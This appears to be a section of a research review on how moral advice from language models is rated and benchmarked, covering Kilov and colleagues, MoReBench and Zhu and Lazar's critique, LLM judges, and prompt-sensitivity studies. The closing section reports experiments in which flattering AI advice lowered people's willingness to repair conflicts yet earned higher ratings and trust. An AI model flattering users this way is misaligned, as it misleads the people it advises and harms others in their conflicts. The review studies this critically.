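| Landes and colleagues, third experiment | Good, absurd or no reasons | Not varied | Always a chatbot |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Same in every version | AI assistant, planner or forum | Matching, not matching or none |
| Zhang and Zhao | Different verdicts | Warm or formal | Always a chatbot |

None of these four experiments varied all three of reasoning quality, style and label. The first two measured whether advice changed people's judgements, but readers who adopt a recommendation without needing an argument might still rate a good argument above a bad one.

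The full experiment would show how much readers reward polish and how much they reward good reasoning. To explain GPT-4's lead over the philosophy students, researchers would also need to know how much GPT-4's passages differed from the students' in each respect. If GPT-4's passages were much more polished but only slightly better reasoned, most of the lead would come from style, even among readers who care more about reasoning.

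## Whether ratings follow the quality of the moral reasoning

An experiment that pairs strong and weak reasoning with both plain and polished prose works only if someone can tell beforehand which reasoning is strong. This was easy in the escaped cat case because the weak answers overlooked a possible injury. It is harder when thoughtful people disagree about what to do. If researchers can't mark a verdict right or wrong, they can use five other standards, but none is reliable alone.

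| Standard | What it asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant considerations | Does the answer mention what matters, such as a hidden injury? | Somebody has to decide what matters, and longer answers mention more |
| Sound weighing | Does each consideration get the weight it deserves? | People who agree on the considerations can still disagree about their weight |
| Consistency | Does the verdict stay the same when only irrelevant details change? | Bad advice can be perfectly consistent |
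| Expert judgement | Do people trained in ethics approve of the answer? | Experts disagree, and may like good prose as much as anyone |
| Effects | Does the person who gets the advice act or fare better? | Effects take time, depend partly on luck, and somebody must say which are good |

How well advice weighs competing considerations is the hardest thing to score. Suppose two advisers agree that a man's sister would want to know about her cat and that the news could spoil her holiday. One tells him to ring her tonight, and the other tells him to wait until she gets home. A marker can reject advice that puts a pleasant holiday above a badly injured cat, but has no agreed scale for ranking these two answers.

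Consistency is the easiest part of moral reasoning to score, but an adviser who told everyone to do nothing would pass every consistency test. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes a similar point about decisions in general.

Experts can catch errors that casual readers miss, but the panel in the pilot with Appiah's column was too small to show which adviser experts prefer. The person asking probably cares most about the advice's effects, but these can also be a misleading guide to its quality. If the man tells his sister, she may fly home early and find the cat well, but the advice would still have been sound.

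### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues asked people to compare moral answers on five skills. The study began with 12 published cases, including the well-known Heinz case, in which a man's dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Using the same form, six models and 22 people recruited online listed up to five morally relevant features of a case, divided 100 points of importance among them, gave a reason for each, recommended an action and identified what further information was needed.

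The researchers used each model's first answer to each case. For the human answers, they picked the best of four to six, preferring those with the most extensive and persuasive justifications. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers. The researchers called every writer a "participant" in the questions, so the wording gave no hint that some were machines.

The results are coefficients that compare each model with the human answers, which are set at zero. GPT-4o's coefficient for identifying relevant features was 0.33. Under the formula that links reward-model scores to raters' choices, this is a win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.33), or about 58%. The next table gives win rates calculated the same way for every model that differed reliably from the human answers. Its last column covers a second experiment with new cases.

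| Skill | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek V3 54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45%, DeepSeek V3 47% |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 42%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 46% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 55% | None |
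| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3 55%, Llama 3.3 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 54% | Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead |

On the published cases, no model did reliably worse than the human answers on any skill. But the cases may have been easier for the models because they could have appeared in the training data, and because their writers had already removed almost every irrelevant detail. A four-sentence description of a theft, for example, leaves a model much less work to do in finding the relevant facts.

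The new cases came from an unpublished collection. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 30 of them with less morally loaded language and added irrelevant details, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. In one, an adviser has to notice that the moral issue is the children's welfare when a volunteer called Ethan visits a home that wants to adopt a cat. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and they try to hug him. The irrelevant details include that it has rained, a train goes by, and Ethan is slim and tall. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else.

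Three of the six models now fell reliably below the lay answers at identifying relevant features, and the other three were about level with them. This suggests that raters weren't responding only to the models' prose, since the same models filling in the same form should then have kept their lead. Raters also judged the skills separately. They rated Gemini 1.5 Flash below the lay answers at identifying relevant features but above them at noticing missing information, whereas a general liking for its style would have raised both ratings.

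The reversal has other possible explanations. The coefficients only compare the models with the lay answers, so better lay answers would also have lowered every model's coefficient. Claude's coefficient for identifying relevant features fell by 0.49 between the experiments and DeepSeek's by 0.31. Each has a margin of error of nearly 0.2, so both falls are compatible with a drop of about 0.4 for all the models. A different group of 22 people wrote the lay answers to the new cases, and most raters lived in the UK instead of North America. Kilov and colleagues could have tested the effect of the irrelevant details more directly by giving everyone the same cases with and without them.

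They also acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced raters. They suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or the reverse, so that both sets read alike. Until someone does this, the size of each lead or deficit remains uncertain, though the reversal suggests that raters pay some attention to content.

It also isn't always obvious which details are irrelevant. In another of the new cases, Sakura must decide whether to take her sister Hinata off a breathing machine, and Hinata has left no instructions. The story mentions that both sisters enjoyed windsurfing. A person trying to work out what Hinata would have wanted might reasonably consider this, since it may show what kind of life she valued, even though it seems like one of the distracting details.

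On average, 72% of raters sided with the majority in the first experiment and 73% in the second. Kilov and colleagues call this good consistency, but random choices would have produced an average majority of a little over 60%, given the roughly nine to 12 judgements per comparison that the number of raters implies. Raters agreed more than chance would predict, but they were far from unanimous on many comparisons.

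The second experiment also included answers by nine professional philosophers, and raters did not reliably prefer these to the lay answers on any skill. Kilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the lay writers reasoned about as well as the philosophers. It could equally mean that lay raters don't recognise expert reasoning. We can't tell which from the ratings, because the first explanation assumes that the raters judge reasoning well and the second assumes that the philosophers reason better. The lay answers were also the best of several, and philosophical training may add little in everyday cases about friends and families.

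### Scoring answers against philosophers' criteria

A list of criteria makes the standard explicit before anyone reads an answer. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates. These experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each list. The paper reports 20 to 49 criteria per dilemma, higher than the 10 to 30 that Zhu and Lazar report.

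Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and criteria for things an answer should avoid have negative weights. In simplified form:

> score = 100 × weight of the criteria satisfied ÷ total weight

An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. Suppose the list for the cat case had three criteria: mention a possible hidden injury (3), mention that the sister has a right to know (2), and avoid recommending a lie (−3). An answer that says "Tell her, because the cat may be hurt" satisfies the first and third, so it earns 6 of 8 points and scores 75 out of 100.

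Such lists could favour one verdict, so Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions to 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55 on the study's scale). Arguments that the experts deliberately made weaker scored differently from the strong ones. These checks suggest that the criteria measure something about reasoning, not just agreement with the philosophers' verdicts.

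Models did best at avoiding harmful advice, satisfying 81% of the criteria on average, and worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together, satisfying 48%. (These averages come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match the table's rows.) Someone reading for a general impression could easily miss a failure to connect the considerations, because an answer that lists five of them and then gives a verdict looks much like one that explains how they fit together.

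Length affects these scores too, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report each score divided by the model's average answer length in thousands of characters. This correction is severe enough to reverse rankings. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters drops to 20, while one that scores 45 with 1,500 characters drops to 30. Before the correction, the largest model led in none of the five model families they compared, and after it, in four.

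Chiu and colleagues found a negligible correlation between chatbots' moral reasoning scores on *MoReBench* and their rankings on Chatbot Arena. This is weak evidence that general popularity is unrelated to the quality of moral reasoning. The comparison covers only about 14 models, so even a correlation of 0.2 would have a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. Arena votes also mostly concern subjects other than morality. Finally, the main *MoReBench* scores are for the thinking traces that models produce before their final answers, and these scores did not reliably predict the scores of the answers.

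In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar objected that the low scores were due more to the test than to the models. The philosophers wrote lists of criteria, but the models wrote open answers, and a sensible answer doesn't mention everything that could matter. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, then checked how much of the philosophers' lists they covered.

| Model | Score when writing criteria | Score when answering |
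|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Four small models | 81.2 to 86.2 | 53.5 to 58.4 |

The leading models could evidently identify many considerations that they left out of their answers, but so could the small models, one of which has only about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On average, the leading models scored 15 points higher than the small ones when answering but only three points higher when writing criteria, so listing considerations hardly separates strong models from weak ones. One possible reason is that many considerations, such as the interests of everyone affected, are so general that any long list will cover them. Scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma would show how much of the coverage comes from such general considerations.

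People who ask for advice also read an answer, not a checklist. If a model can recognize that the cat might have a hidden injury but its answer leaves this out, the man gets worse advice. Zhu and Lazar's result supports the claim that models understand more than their answers show, but it doesn't establish how good those answers are.

Zhu and Lazar also think many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow and break the test's own rule that most good answers should be able to meet them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test, with GPT-5.4 proposing changes and Gemini reviewing them. Under the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Part of this rise may come from correcting a real fault, but looser criteria are also easier for a careless adviser to satisfy. The deliberately weak arguments that Chiu and colleagues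 collected would be a good way to check the new criteria, which should still give those arguments low scores if they are fair.

Neither paper compares the models' open answers with answers from people given the same instructions. Zhu and Lazar point out that without this comparison, nobody can tell whether satisfying 60% of the philosophers' criteria is better or worse than a person would do.

### Whether an automated judge escapes the problem of style

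Both teams used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge whether an answer satisfied each criterion. Style has less scope to affect a yes-or-no judgement about one point than an overall rating, but the model may still be more likely to mark a criterion as met when the answer names the consideration outright ("this raises a question of trust") than when the answer implies it ("she'd never leave the cat with you again").

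Chiu and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts on about 7,000 pairs of answers and criteria. On a measure where 100 means perfect agreement, the judge scored 76 on the group of answers it handled worst. GPT-5 scored 77 and cost about 80 times as much. The researchers checked that the judge was not much less accurate for particular models, but this did not test whether it gives the same reasons the same marks in plain and polished prose.

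The wording of the criteria matters too. In the matched pairs described earlier, answers satisfied the human-written version 81.4% of the time and the model-written version 89.4%. Zhu and Lazar attribute the gap to people's habit of putting several demands into one criterion, such as whether a solution is both "suitable and humane". The gap may also arise because all three language models involved use similar phrases, which makes it easier for one to match another's criteria to the third's answer. Human markers could test this by scoring the same pairs.

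Some criteria may also directly reward the way chatbots usually write. Zhu and Lazar found 5,748 cases where a model's list included a point missing from the philosophers' list, and 2,542 cases of the reverse. Many of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Balance can be a virtue in moral reasoning, but chatbots write this way by habit, and an answer can sound balanced without weighing any considerations. Zhu and Lazar accept that philosophers might dispute whether all this material counts as moral content.

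### Verdicts that change with the wording

One sign of poor reasoning is a verdict that changes when nothing relevant has changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this with dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. The model had to say which of two groups should die. They then made small changes to the prompt, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", swapping their order, or rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a question.

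Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the four models tested this way, but it still changed about 20% of its answers when the labels became letters and about 37% when the two case numbers swapped places. It gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The smaller Llama 2 7B did so for none of them.

The 12.6% figure makes the model look less stable than it is, because one changed answer across the 16 versions counts as a failure. If each new version independently had a 13% chance of changing the model's answer, the model would give the same answer to all 16 only about 12% of the time. The researchers also generated the answers with some randomness, so some would probably have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

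Instability also matters more in some dilemmas than in others. Oh and Demberg checked whether three versions of a prompt produced the same choice in dilemmas where the groups differed in only one respect. When the choice was between people and pets, Llama 3.1 70B gave conflicting answers 16% of the time. When the groups differed only in gender, it did so 70% of the time, close to the 75% that coin tosses would produce. A person who thinks gender shouldn't matter might also choose at random, but it looks bad that labels and punctuation helped to determine the model's choice.

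These are older models giving one-word answers to artificial dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used more realistic cases and compared the models with people. In their first study, 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas, some about making a personal sacrifice to help others and some about breaking a moral rule for a greater good. The models were more altruistic than the people and more inclined to recommend doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

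A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the phrasing of the question. People did not show this bias. In an invented example, the man with the cat asks a model, "Should I tell my sister?" and it says no, because the cat is fine and the news would only worry her. He then asks, "Should I keep this from my sister?" and it says no again, because she trusted him and deserves honesty. Each answer could sound thoughtful, but they contradict each other, so they don't help him decide. A third study found the same pattern in the models with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

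Flipping between "tell her" and "don't tell her" is a fault on any moral view, but whether omission bias is a fault depends partly on one's moral views, since some people think doing harm is much worse than allowing it.

GPT-4o can give different verdicts on the same question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that when researchers asked it 1,000 times whether to divert the runaway trolley, it said yes in 41.5% of its answers, said no in 30.7%, and avoided a clear verdict in most of the others. Two people who each got a definite answer would have about a 49% chance of getting opposite ones. GPT-4o was much more consistent about pushing a man off a footbridge, which it never endorsed.

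A rater who reads only one answer can't detect this inconsistency, because it appears only when answers to different phrasings of the question are compared. Two advisers might write the same good answer and get the same ratings, even if one of them would have reversed its answer had the question been phrased differently. Adding more raters or more careful ones wouldn't help unless they also saw answers to other versions of the question. The blind studies that used a model's first answer to each dilemma therefore measured how well readers received that answer, and could not show how dependable the adviser was.

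Training on people's ratings may have caused some of the inconsistency. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found the biases in the version further trained as a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the version without that training did not show them, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect or avoid such biases, and that researchers should test for inconsistent answers directly. The comparison involves only one family of models, and it can't show which part of the chatbot training was responsible, because that training includes more than ratings.

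### Preferring advice that flatters

Raters who can see everything relevant in an answer may still prefer the worse one. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026, compared an AI model that flattered people about their part in a conflict with one that did not. People who got the flattering advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Yet in both experiments that measured people's opinions of the AI, they rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

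The effects remained after the researchers controlled for the advice's style and who people thought had written it. In the simple model of a rating, this leaves content as the most likely source of the preference. The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. The researchers suggest that this may be why people became less willing to make amends, although they did not plan that analysis in advance.

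Suppose the man decided not to tell his sister about the cat, and now asks whether he did anything wrong. Here are two invented answers:

> You did nothing wrong. You watched the cat closely all week, and one open window could happen to anyone.

> You should still tell her. The cat could have a hidden injury, and your sister would want it checked.

Both answers are 19 words long, plain and easy to read, so if the man rates the first higher, it's because he likes what it says. That answer is poor because it defends the open window, which he didn't ask about, and leaves out his sister, who has the most at stake apart from the cat. Making it blunter or more elegant wouldn't fix that. It would have to take his sister into account, and the man might then like it less.

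If people rate moral advice by how much it agrees with them, their ratings would follow its content closely but would not reward good reasoning. Ratings could therefore favour worse advice even in an experiment that removed every difference in style. Telling people about the problem may not help much, since warnings about flattery slightly lowered users' trust in a chatbot but did not reliably make them less sure they were right.

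Being less willing to repair a conflict isn't always a mistake, because some people apologise too readily and some conflicts are the other person's fault. The claim that flattering advice is worse therefore depends on the assumption that at least a good share of the participants had something to put right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, which can differ from what they later did.

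Flattery is probably a smaller problem in the blind comparisons with students and columnists, because those raters were reading about somebody else's dilemma and had no reason to be pleased when GPT-4 told a letter writer that he was a good husband. The problem is greater when people rate advice about their own lives, as chatbot users do when they give feedback on its answers. Researchers could measure it by having both sides of a conflict rate the same answers. If a man in a dispute with his sister gave a reassuring answer 6 out of 7 and she gave it 2, the average of 4 would hide their disagreement about whether it was good advice.
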